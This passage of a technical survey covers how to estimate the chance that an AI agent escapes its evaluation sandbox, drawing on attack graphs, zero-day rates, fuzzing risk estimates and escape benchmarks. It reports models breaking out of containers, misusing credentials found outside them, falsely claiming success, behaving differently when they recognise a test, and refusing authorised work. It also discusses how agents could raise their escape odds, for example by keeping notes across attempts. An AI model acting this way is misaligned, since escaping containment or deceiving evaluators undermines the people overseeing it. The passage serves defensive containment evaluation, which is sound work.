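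The third measure, d₃, uses a Bayesian attack graph with an extra node for each product, which represents the attacker's ability to exploit it. This is similar to the correction that Homer and colleagues made for browser flaws. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a 0.08 chance of being able to exploit a given product and, if he can, a 0.9 chance of succeeding against each copy. The effect of diversity then depends on how the barriers are arranged:

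| Arrangement | Attacker's chance if both barriers use the same product | If they use different products |
|---|---|---|
| He must pass both | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| Passing either is enough | 0.079 | 0.154 |

Using different products for the two barriers cuts an attacker's chance of success tenfold if the attacker must pass both. If passing either one is enough, using different products nearly doubles the chance, because the attacker can look for flaws in either product. An evaluator who runs two different gateways side by side for diversity could therefore make an escape more likely.

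The measure d₃ is the lowest chance that any mix of products could achieve, divided by the actual chance. In the first row, that is 0.0064 ÷ 0.0648, or about 0.1. In the second it is 1, because no other mix would lower the chance.

The weak point is the assumed probability of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues get it by giving an unknown flaw a CVSS score of 0.8 and dividing by 10, so it has all the faults of CVSS-based probabilities. Dividing one probability by another does not remove the problem, because in the first row, doubling the 0.08 also doubles d₃.

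All three measures also require a judgment about how different two products are. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the Chrome browser that Google published nine minutes apart, from separate lines of development, and found that about an eighth of the files differed. Shared code is only a rough guide to shared flaws, because a small change can remove a serious flaw that a large change would leave in place. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) adapts d₃ to use the similarity between products' vulnerabilities instead.

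Zhang and colleagues tested their measures only in simulations, on networks they generated from a few real ones. Diversity helped more when an attacker could initially reach 10% of the possible exploits than when they could reach half. It also protected better against simple worms, which could exploit one to three products, than against more capable attackers. This second result suggests that diversity would be less effective at containing a strong AI agent, which may be able to exploit most of the products in its environment.

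Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) also used simulations in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, and found that diversity does not always make a whole network more secure. Much depends on the quality of the alternatives, since replacing half the copies of a good product with a bad one gives the attacker new flaws to use. Chen and colleagues also found that treating the flaws in different products as independent overstates the effort an attacker needs.

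### Does needing more zero-days make an attack less likely?

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker is less likely to have several zero-days that work on the same network at once than to have one, because somebody eventually discloses and fixes each flaw. If the flaws were independent and each was available with probability p, the chance of having k of them would be pᵏ. They mention this exponential fall but do not rely on it.

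If a defender adds a barrier to every existing route and changes nothing else, the attacker needs one more flaw on top of everything needed before. The attacker's chance of success then cannot rise, however the flaws are related. But it may fall only slightly if an attacker who finds the first flaw will almost certainly find the second.

Using k to compare two different designs is less reliable. Suppose every flaw is independent and available to the attacker with probability 0.1. The first design has one route out, which needs one flaw, so k is 1 and the attacker's chance of escape is 10%. The second has 20 separate routes that each need two flaws, so k is 2. Each route has only a 1% chance of being open, but the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The second design is riskier despite its higher k, because k depends only on the easiest route and not on the number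 of routes.

The argument from limited lifetimes also looks weaker given how long zero-days can last. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites a study in which zero-day attacks lasted 19 to 900 days, and 312 on average, before anyone disclosed the flaw. At that average, an attacker who obtained a new flaw every 100 days would have about three at any time. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four zero-days to spread. Wang and colleagues cite it as proof that defenders must plan for several at once. Stuxnet's use of four doesn't show that it needed them all, since some were alternative ways to spread.

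An AI agent can find flaws during a test instead of storing them beforehand, so the effort it needs depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding the necessary flaw on each attempt at a barrier. If it must pass two barriers and start again after any failure, it needs 100 tries from the start on average. If it can stay behind the first barrier while it works on the second, it needs about 20 attempts in total. During a long test, an extra barrier may therefore add to the agent's effort rather than multiply it.

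The same skill can also uncover distinct flaws if they are similar enough. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) examines Google's record of 380 zero-days that attackers used between 2014 and 2025. Almost 71% were memory corruption, a type of flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An agent that is good at finding these flaws in one product has an advantage with many others, although products differ in how many they contain. Two products may even share a flaw if both use the same software library. Wang and colleagues' method can count the shared flaw once, but only if whoever builds the model knows about the library.

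### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Wang and colleagues' model has no probabilities, so an administrator who is unsure about something in the network has to assume the worst. If an insider might help the attacker, the administrator must assume the attacker has that insider's access from the start, which lowers k. In the extreme case, where every machine might have a disloyal user, the method is useless because k is 0 everywhere and no improvement can raise it.

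The model also covers only attacks that travel over a network to a vulnerable service. Wang and colleagues note that it misses attacks such as a time bomb, malicious code that waits inside a machine until a set time. They had not tested k against real attacks. That would require records of many attacks and full details of the networks, including firewall rules and user permissions, and they knew of no suitable collection.

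For containment, the most important limit is that every unknown flaw has equal weight. A flaw in heavily tested virtualisation software adds 1 to the count, k, and so does a flaw in a hastily written internal tool. An agent with a 50% chance of finding each of two easy flaws has a 25% chance of escaping if it needs both, but it might have only a 1% chance if it needs a single hard flaw. The papers' example of a "zero-day" in a firewall is a weak or default password, which an agent may get past with almost no effort even though it adds 1 to k.

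Wang and colleagues suggested giving different flaws different weights. In *Network Attack Surface* (2018), Zhang and colleagues call the assumption that flaws are equally likely a "key limitation" of the group's earlier work. They instead estimate each product's relative likelihood of having an exploitable zero-day from features of its code, such as the number of points where outside data can enter. They warn that these estimates are only useful for comparing products and do not give the actual probability of an attack.

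## Estimating the chance that unknown flaws exist and are found

Counting zero-days gives every unknown flaw the same weight, but an escape probability needs a number for each one. If a component has no known flaw, the step probability is

P(success) = P(a usable flaw exists) × P(the agent finds it | it exists) × P(the agent exploits it | it finds it).

Evaluators can measure the last factor by showing an agent a known flaw and counting how often it succeeds. The first two are much harder to measure because nobody can list the unknown flaws.

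### Assumed values and expert judgement

The simplest approach is to give every component the same prior, a probability chosen before looking at any evidence, such as Zhang and colleagues' 0.08. If 20 components each have an independent 5% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The result depends on how the evaluator divides up the software. Counting one service as five components instead of one raises its estimated chance of a flaw from 5% to about 23%.

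Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2025), in *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a prior for weaknesses that have no CVE. One of their examples is a hypothetical attack on solar-power equipment. One step in it has no CVE and therefore no EPSS score, so they multiply four of its CVSS ratings to get 0.473. They combine this with a prior of 0.5, which they call a toy value. They also assume a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.05 for the prior and 0.20 for the CVSS figure. The more certain number then gets more weight:

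(0.5/0.05² + 0.473/0.20²) ÷ (1/0.05² + 1/0.20²) = 0.498

The prior has 16 times the weight of the CVSS figure, so the result is almost equal to the prior. With a prior of 0.1, the same formula would give 0.12. Researchers had also already described the attack used in this step. For an unknown flaw, an evaluator would have to guess both whether it exists and how exploitable it is.

Huang and colleagues then multiply the result by an expert's rating of how feasible the attack is: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 0.75 for moderately high and 1 for high. They chose 0.75 because the equipment was poorly protected but nobody had seen a real attacker use these flaws against a power grid. The final figure is 0.374.

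An expert can consider factors that no database records, such as how hastily someone wrote an internal tool. But the rating scale is coarse. An expert who thinks an attack is nearly impossible can only cut the estimate to a quarter, and changing the rating from medium to high doubles it. Experts on sandbox escapes also get little feedback, so they can't easily learn whether the events they put at 10% happen about 10% of the time.

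### Rates from past flaws

Another approach is to assume that flaws in a product will keep becoming public at the same average rate as in the past. If that rate is λ per year and flaws become public independently, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) provides the kind of record this method needs. It compares five products for running AI-written code, each built on a different isolation engine. Three use small virtual machines, one uses ordinary containers, and one uses gVisor, which puts an imitation kernel between the program and the real one. The attack surface column below gives the number of system features, out of 14 associated with known attacks, that a program in the sandbox could reach. The figures are from May 2026.

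| Product (engine) | Attack surface, out of 14 | Flaws published in 24 months | Flaws that might allow escape | Engine version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 2 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| e2b, self-hosted (Firecracker) | 7 | 2 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months |
| gVisor | 5 | 3 | 0 | Current |
| daytona (runc) | 11 | 4 | 4 | Current |

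The container engine, runc, had four escape flaws in two years, a rate of two per year. The formula gives an 86% chance of at least one more within a year. But three of the four came out on the same day and were variants of one problem. Counting those three as one event halves the rate and lowers the chance to 63%.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov list no CVEs for Firecracker from 2021 to 2025, then two in 2026, both of which might allow an escape. A rate based on the first five years would have been zero. Firecracker also had the strictest limit they measured on an engine's requests to the host's kernel. A small attack surface restricts which code an attacker can reach, but that code can still contain flaws.

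The engine counts also leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 CVEs in the same 24 months. Some of those flaws could let an agent out of a container but not directly out of a virtual machine, so comparing runc's four flaws with Firecracker's two makes containers look safer than they are.

Publication dates are a poor guide to when a flaw existed. For gVisor's four most recent flaws, the developers released the fix between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared. Developers of the other engines with published flaws usually released the fix and the announcement together, but developers of products built on those engines could be slow to adopt the fix. The arrakis developers had skipped 12 engine releases, including fixes for two serious flaws. Once a flaw is public, an agent may be able to look it up instead of discovering it.

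### When a product has no record of flaws

Libkrun has no published flaws, which could mean that its code is sound, that nobody has looked hard, or that the developers fixed flaws without announcing them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider sound code improbable for any substantial program. They think lack of scrutiny is the most likely explanation, because they found no public automated testing of libkrun and no academic study of it. They leave libkrun out of their ranking by past flaws and call its risk "unmeasured".

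A clean record can mean that a program has few flaws or that few people have looked for them. Suppose one program has a single flaw, which the public has a 10% chance of finding in a given period. Another has ten flaws, but so few people examine it that each has only a 1% chance of being found. Both programs have about a 90% chance of a clean record. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how much effort people have put into searching.

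Evidence that developers looked for flaws can also mislead. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written automated tests for 18 parts of the program, including the one that contained the escape flaw. Their public process checked that the tests compiled but did not run them. An outside reviewer found the flaw by hand.

### Estimating what testing has missed

Fuzzing automatically tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Even if a long session finds nothing, there is some chance that the next input will reveal a flaw, called the residual risk. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates a limit on this risk with a method from ecology. A biologist who keeps seeing species for the first time can infer that many more remain unseen. In software, the "species" are pieces of code that the tests reach.

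A new input can't reveal a new flaw without doing something new, so under this model

residual risk ≤ chance of reaching new code ≤ expected number of new pieces of code.

The Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next input will follow a new path through the program. It divides the number of paths followed exactly once by the number of inputs tried. In one of Böhme's examples, the estimate after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million. At that rate, a fuzzer trying 1,000 inputs a second would find nearly two new paths a day on average. Most new paths contain no flaw, so the chance of finding a flaw may be far lower.

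*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the estimator can be badly wrong because pieces of code tend to run together. In one example, the hundredth input enters a long branch for the first time, and the number of pieces reached exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability because it exceeds 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece that no other input reached. Three inputs did, so the new estimate is 3/100 = 0.03.

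The new method is much more accurate than the old one, but it still overestimates residual risk. On four programs with real bugs, its estimates were roughly 40 to 350 times too high, compared with roughly 120 to 3,600 times for the old method. Overestimating risk is safe, but an estimate that is 350 times too high may not help an evaluator choose between two sandboxes.

The estimate can also be too low. Many modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for purely random inputs substantially underestimate the risk for these fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the session. When Lee and Böhme tested estimators meant for this situation, one was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and their own was too high by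 a factor of about 33.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this line of reasoning. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish are in both. The paper argues that this method doesn't work for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the samples are not independent. It concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about the flaws that remain.

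*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) argues that an estimate of residual risk can be valid, but only for flaws that the fuzzer used, or an attacker with a similar one, could find. For example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never trigger a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. An AI agent can read the program's code and work out which unusual conditions to create, so a low residual risk against a fuzzer doesn't imply a low risk against an agent.

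### Flaws as missing parts of the graph

Some researchers model the defender's ignorance instead of estimating the probability of a flaw. In *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023), the attacker's attack graph is the defender's graph plus an extra edge for each zero-day. In the paper's seven-node example, two extra edges open more attack paths to the targets. *CyGym* (2025), a simulator, gives the attacker some actions that the defender doesn't know about. When the defender discovers and analyses one of these during the attack, it becomes a known action.

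*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) removes nodes from the defender's graph and finds that defences chosen from an incomplete graph work less well, for example when the defender knows only 75% of the nodes. An evaluator could remove nodes in the same way to test how much a containment plan depends on a complete graph. To get a probability, the evaluator would still have to assume how many parts of the graph are missing and where.

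*Pro-ZD* (Basta, Ben Hmida and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by looking for risky connections to important machines and blocking them. An agent can't exploit a flaw, known or unknown, in a service it can't reach. Blocking these connections reduces the risk, but the method doesn't measure it.

### How AI changes the rate of discovery

Past discovery rates mostly reflect searches by people and conventional tools. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits. The average time from initial discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 6% of the flaws in a private stockpile.

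AI models can now search much faster. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, publishes a count of the flaws they have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
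| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) put the number reported at 1,596. The two totals may not cover the same models, but the increase is large. Anthropic attributes the gap between candidates and reports to the time people need to check the candidates.

A candidate in these counts is only a crash or a hypothesis that nobody has checked, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to developers without an independent check, and a "confirmed" flaw may be one that somebody had already reported. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 1,654 duplicates and only 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It also counts only 217 fixes, compared with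 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. However, KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public count leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partner companies find and fix in their own software.

The count includes flaws in software that evaluators rely on. Claude found one of Firecracker's two recent escape flaws and a flaw in runc. Old code that had seemed safe became riskier, even though it hadn't changed, because AI models had started searching it for flaws.

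AI also helps defenders find flaws. Project Glasswing gave a group of companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) finds that large US technology firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so defenders apparently found the extra flaws before attackers did.

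AI can help developers fix flaws in containment, but it also makes agents better at finding the flaws that remain. Suppose the expected number of flaws an agent finds during a test is 0.1, which gives it a 10% chance of finding at least one. If developers fix half the flaws but a new model is ten times as likely to find each remaining one, the expected number rises to 0.5 and the chance to 39%. Evaluators who install fixes slowly keep more of the old flaws while testing agents that are better at finding them.

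Scanning an environment with one model also doesn't clear it for another. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. They found 121 distinct potential issues. Only one model found 100 of these, two models found 20, and all three found just one. A standard formula from ecology would turn this small overlap into an estimate of at least

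(2/3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 167

further issues that all three missed. The objections to counting flaws like fish apply here as well. The models may share blind spots, which would make the estimate too low, and some of the 100 may not be real flaws, which would make it too high.

### What a proof can rule out

Testing can miss a flaw, but a mathematical proof can show that a certain type of flaw is absent. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. This kind of work used to be slow; verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

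If a proof rules out a flaw, an evaluator can set that flaw's probability to zero, but only within the proof's limits. For example, one new proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, provided that they run only one task at a time. It doesn't rule out other flaws, such as a password left in a readable file.

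Proofs about memory errors are still valuable, since memory corruption made up almost 71% of the zero-days in Google's record. If a component had a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw and its flaws followed the same pattern, excluding all memory corruption would leave a chance of about 3%. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* is as sceptical of program verification as of fuzzing. That scepticism is reasonable for the remaining 3%, because the proof doesn't cover other kinds of flaws.

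### One number or a range

A single number hides how uncertain most of these inputs are. Suppose an agent must find an unknown flaw in each of two barriers to escape. The evaluator puts the agent's chance of getting past the first barrier between 1% and 20%, and the second between 0.5% and 10%. If the barriers are independent, the escape probability is between 0.005% and 2%. A central estimate of about 0.1% would be well below a limit of 0.5%, but the top of the range is four times that limit.

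Combining the two highest values may exaggerate the range, because both guesses are unlikely to be far too low at once. The evaluator can instead use a computer to draw many random values for each input and look at how the results are distributed. However, if the agent is more skilled than the evaluator thinks, both guesses will be too low for the same reason, and the top of the range becomes much more plausible.

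Huang and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of their solar-power step but leave carrying it through the later steps to future work. Their figures imply a 95% range of about 0.40 to 0.59 before the expert's adjustment and 0.30 to 0.45 after it. They enter only the central value, 0.374, into the attack graph and get a 0.4706 chance, without a range, that the whole attack succeeds.

The paper also includes a small sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how much the result changes. Varying the assumed error of the CVSS figure between 0.05 and 0.80 changes the result for the step by less than 3%. However, the analysis doesn't vary the prior, which has a much larger effect: lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the result by about three quarters.

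A very wide range may not help someone decide whether to run a test. If the limit is 0.5%, a range of 0.005% to 2% supports either decision. For a single run, a decision based on expected harm needs only the average probability. The range matters over many runs, because the average doesn't separate a lasting flaw from bad luck in a single run.

The decision can be clear even when one input has a wide range. Suppose the same environment has a misconfiguration that gives the agent a separate 5% chance of escape. The total is then between 5% and 7%. Even the low end is far above the limit, so the evaluator should fix the misconfiguration first. Sensitivity analysis can then show which of the two barriers is more worth testing. If no practical test would settle the question, the evaluator can plan for the top of the range and accept that some of the precautions may be unnecessary.

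## Measured success rates of AI agents

Step probabilities are hard to measure for human intruders, who don't repeat the same attack a hundred times under observation. With an AI agent, evaluators can set up a machine with a known weakness, run the agent against it many times and record how often it gets through. This gives a measured success frequency for a specific agent, which neither CVSS nor EPSS can provide.

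### Escaping from a container

SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues published in March 2026, is the closest test to the problem of containment. Its 18 tasks cover three layers of container software: four involve orchestration software, which manages groups of containers; eight involve the runtime, which starts and runs each container; and six involve the host's kernel. To succeed, the agent must read a short text in a file outside the container and submit it exactly. This strict test is necessary because some models falsely report success, as DeepSeek-R1 did in 87% of the runs it failed.

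A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long a specialist would need:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Type of weakness | Specialist's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious misconfigurations | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | Well-known weaknesses that take a little searching | 10–30 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | Weaknesses that need specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes–2 hours |
| 4 | 2 | Complex published flaws | 30–60 minutes |
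| 5 | 3 | Kernel or runtime flaws that need deep knowledge | 1–2 hours |

Two more experts rated the tasks independently. Agreement among the three was 0.82, where 1 is full agreement. CVSS raters in Wunder and colleagues' survey agreed far less about scope.

Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 90 runs per model. The token limit per run was 2.5 million for the first models and 100 million for newer ones. The rates below for the newer models are calculated from the number of failed runs that Marchand and colleagues report.

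| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that ended in escape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

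The paper also gives a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5. The two figures may differ because the 13 runs that errors interrupted were counted differently in each.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped much less often as difficulty increased. Each escaped in 40% of runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Their overall rates of about 50% therefore imply that they escaped in nearly every run at levels 1 and 2. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries.

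All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures came after it crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit. Crashes also account for 47% to 65% of the failures of the other three newer models. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real system it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. Measured success rates include the effect of these failures, but MulVAL can't represent them because it assumes that an attacker never loses anything they have gained. If an evaluator's software restarts a crashed sandbox and lets the agent continue, however, the measured 84% success rate is too low.

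### Tokens, hints and refusals

When Marchand and colleagues average over all the tasks, the success rate rises steadily with the token budget, but the pattern can differ for a single weakness. In one task, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent has to do a minimum amount of work before it can succeed. In another, some successful runs were short and others long, so many short attempts might work better than one long one. Marchand and colleagues warn that seeing no successes at a small budget doesn't rule out a weakness.

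They also ran a version in which they told the agent what the weakness was. This separates finding a weakness from exploiting it. With budgets above 100,000 tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks. If an agent escapes in 20% of runs without a hint and 40% with one, it presumably finds the weakness by itself about half the time. The same reasoning doesn't work for GPT-5, whose success rate hardly changed with the hint at these budgets. Marchand and colleagues suggest that the hint made it narrow its search too early.

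GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. In Marchand and colleagues' records, it stopped before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs, and its messages contained refusals in about 46% of all runs, often because it had not been shown proof of permission. Marchand and colleagues suggest that new training may have weakened its skills, but its 27% success rate also partly reflects these refusals and early stops. An evaluator who used that rate as the step probability for an agent that persistently tries to escape would probably underestimate the risk.

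### Weaknesses that researchers planted

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench contains a deliberate weakness, so each success rate is conditional on that weakness being present. An agent with a rate of 84% might have almost no chance of escaping from a well-built sandbox. To use the rate for a real environment, an evaluator has to multiply it by the chance that the environment has such a weakness. If that chance is 5% and the agent succeeds 40% of the time when the weakness is present, the probability of escape through that weakness is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, assuming the agent tries.

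The results also don't cover zero-days. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that every successful breakout in the original tests used a publicly known vulnerability. The benchmark also excludes attacks on the virtual machine around the container, attacks on hardware and attempts to persuade staff, and nobody monitors the agent for suspicious behaviour. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents escape them.

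The overall rate can't serve as the step probability for a particular weakness either, because it averages over easy and hard tasks. For two barriers, squaring Opus 4.5's average rate gives 0.49² = 24%, but the true probability may be close to 100% if both are easy misconfigurations and close to zero if both need a level 5 exploit. An evaluator should use the results for the most similar tasks, but there are only five runs of each. If an agent succeeds in two of five runs, the 95% confidence interval, by Marchand and colleagues' method, is 12% to 77%.

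The results are most useful for simple misconfigurations, which have no CVSS score. Marchand and colleagues found that the larger models exploited them reliably, and newer models are even stronger. An evaluator who knows that a sandbox has a weakness like those at levels 1 and 2 can simply set the step probability to 1, which is close to the measured rate.

### Turning known flaws into working attacks

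SandboxEscapeBench covers only containers, but *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has limited time to build an attack that runs unauthorised code. The test therefore assumes that the flaw exists and that the agent has found it. It measures the last factor in the formula for unknown flaws, the chance that the agent can exploit a flaw it has found.

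With their usual safeguards off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the model's published results. An evaluator who had used the May figure in an attack graph would soon have been relying on a success rate less than half the current one.

Success rates also depend heavily on the age of the flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploitation. As noze points out, it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. One possible reason is that training data includes descriptions of older flaws, and sometimes published attacks on them. In one of the unintended escapes from SandboxEscapeBench, the model recalled that a default key had been published and where to find it. The newer flaws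 may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the step probability for known flaws should be close to 1 in an environment that still runs old software, and lower in a well-maintained one.

A benchmark also can't show how much better one model is than another if both get perfect scores. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores on several older benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in developing exploits. Two agents that both exploit every old flaw may differ greatly in how likely they are to exploit a new one.

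A few tests have no planted flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, which sets the model a goal against current commercial software and hardware with no prepared way to reach it. The model succeeds only if a usable flaw exists and the model both finds and exploits it, so the success rate combines all three factors for unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than the model before it on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the "Elite" ones. Such a test gives the best kind of evidence about the components it includes, but it is less useful for other components because the chance of an undiscovered flaw varies so much between products.

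### Attacks with many steps

Most of these tests cover one flaw or one boundary, whereas an attack graph combines many. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to move from machine to machine to reach a target. The newsletter writer kenhuangus describes private ranges with misconfigured software, reused passwords and attacks that pass through several machines. Anthropic's testing partners reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges from start to finish.

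Cyber ranges are useful for attack graphs because they test the whole path directly. If an agent has a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent steps, it should complete the path in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰). If it actually completes the path in 70% of runs, the same strengths must be helping it at several steps, or it must be finding routes the graph doesn't contain. If it completes only 10%, it may be running out of tokens or losing track of what it has done. Completing a range once shows that the agent can link the steps together, but it doesn't give a success rate, and a rate measured on one network would depend on that network's layout.

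### Ability and inclination

In all these tests, the agent has instructions to attack. Most agents in an evaluation environment have some other task and would have to decide to leave. Anthropic uses Siren to test whether they do, as *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something helpful outside, such as a file or a credential. The instructions never include permission to leave.

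Anthropic's Siren test has more than 1,700 scenarios, built from 26 weakened sandboxes. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Anthropic separately counts "misaligned use", in which the model uses what it finds in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, but 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

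A separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios measured how often models used outside credentials or files. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The larger figures for reaching outside are more relevant to containment, because an agent that only looks at a forbidden system has still crossed the boundary.

The evaluator's wording of the task can matter more than the choice between two recent models. According to Faisal, telling the model what kind of sandbox it was in and giving it six rules about the boundary made it 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Giving it a tool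 for reporting weaknesses lowered the rate by 7 to 33 points.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that these rates are not probabilities for real use and that better instructions don't replace a correctly configured sandbox. The scenarios are meant to tempt models, so the rates may be too high for ordinary work. They could also be too low if models behave better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit contained signs that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a choice. Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

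Agents have shown the same inclination in other tests. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox while taking a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in AISI's July tests, where agents had internet access. If those runs are among the 122 that AISI reported, only one of the other 79 involved such actions, so the overall rate of 8% is far from the rate in either group.

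Multiplying how often an agent tries to escape by how often it succeeds gives a reliable estimate only if the success rate was measured in situations where the agent would choose to try. If an agent tries to leave in 3% of runs and succeeds in 84% of attempts, multiplying gives an escape rate of about 2.5% of runs, provided a path exists. But the 84% comes from runs in which the agent had to try whether or not the way out looked promising. An agent with another task may try only when the way out is easy, and its success rate could then be close to 100%.

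### Repeated attempts

Evaluators rarely run an agent only once. If each run has the same escape probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is

P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 40% chance of escaping on each independent run, its chance of escaping at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. But if it always escapes from 40% of environments and never from the rest, its chance of escaping from a randomly chosen one stays at 40% however many runs it gets. When success rates vary between environments, using the average in this formula always overestimates the chance of escape over repeated runs of the same environment.

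The formula can also underestimate the chance if agents learn from earlier attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance on its first attempt. Five independent attempts give a 41% chance of at least one escape. But if each failed attempt leaves notes that raise the next one's chance by 5 percentage points, the chances are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and the total is

1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 68%.

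This version of the calculation is exact if each figure is the chance of success given that all earlier attempts failed. Agents can share what they learn through a common memory, files that persist between runs, or messages. Marchand and colleagues tested simple agents and say that a persistent memory might improve the agents' results. The success rates they measured over five separate runs therefore may not predict what five cooperating agents would achieve.

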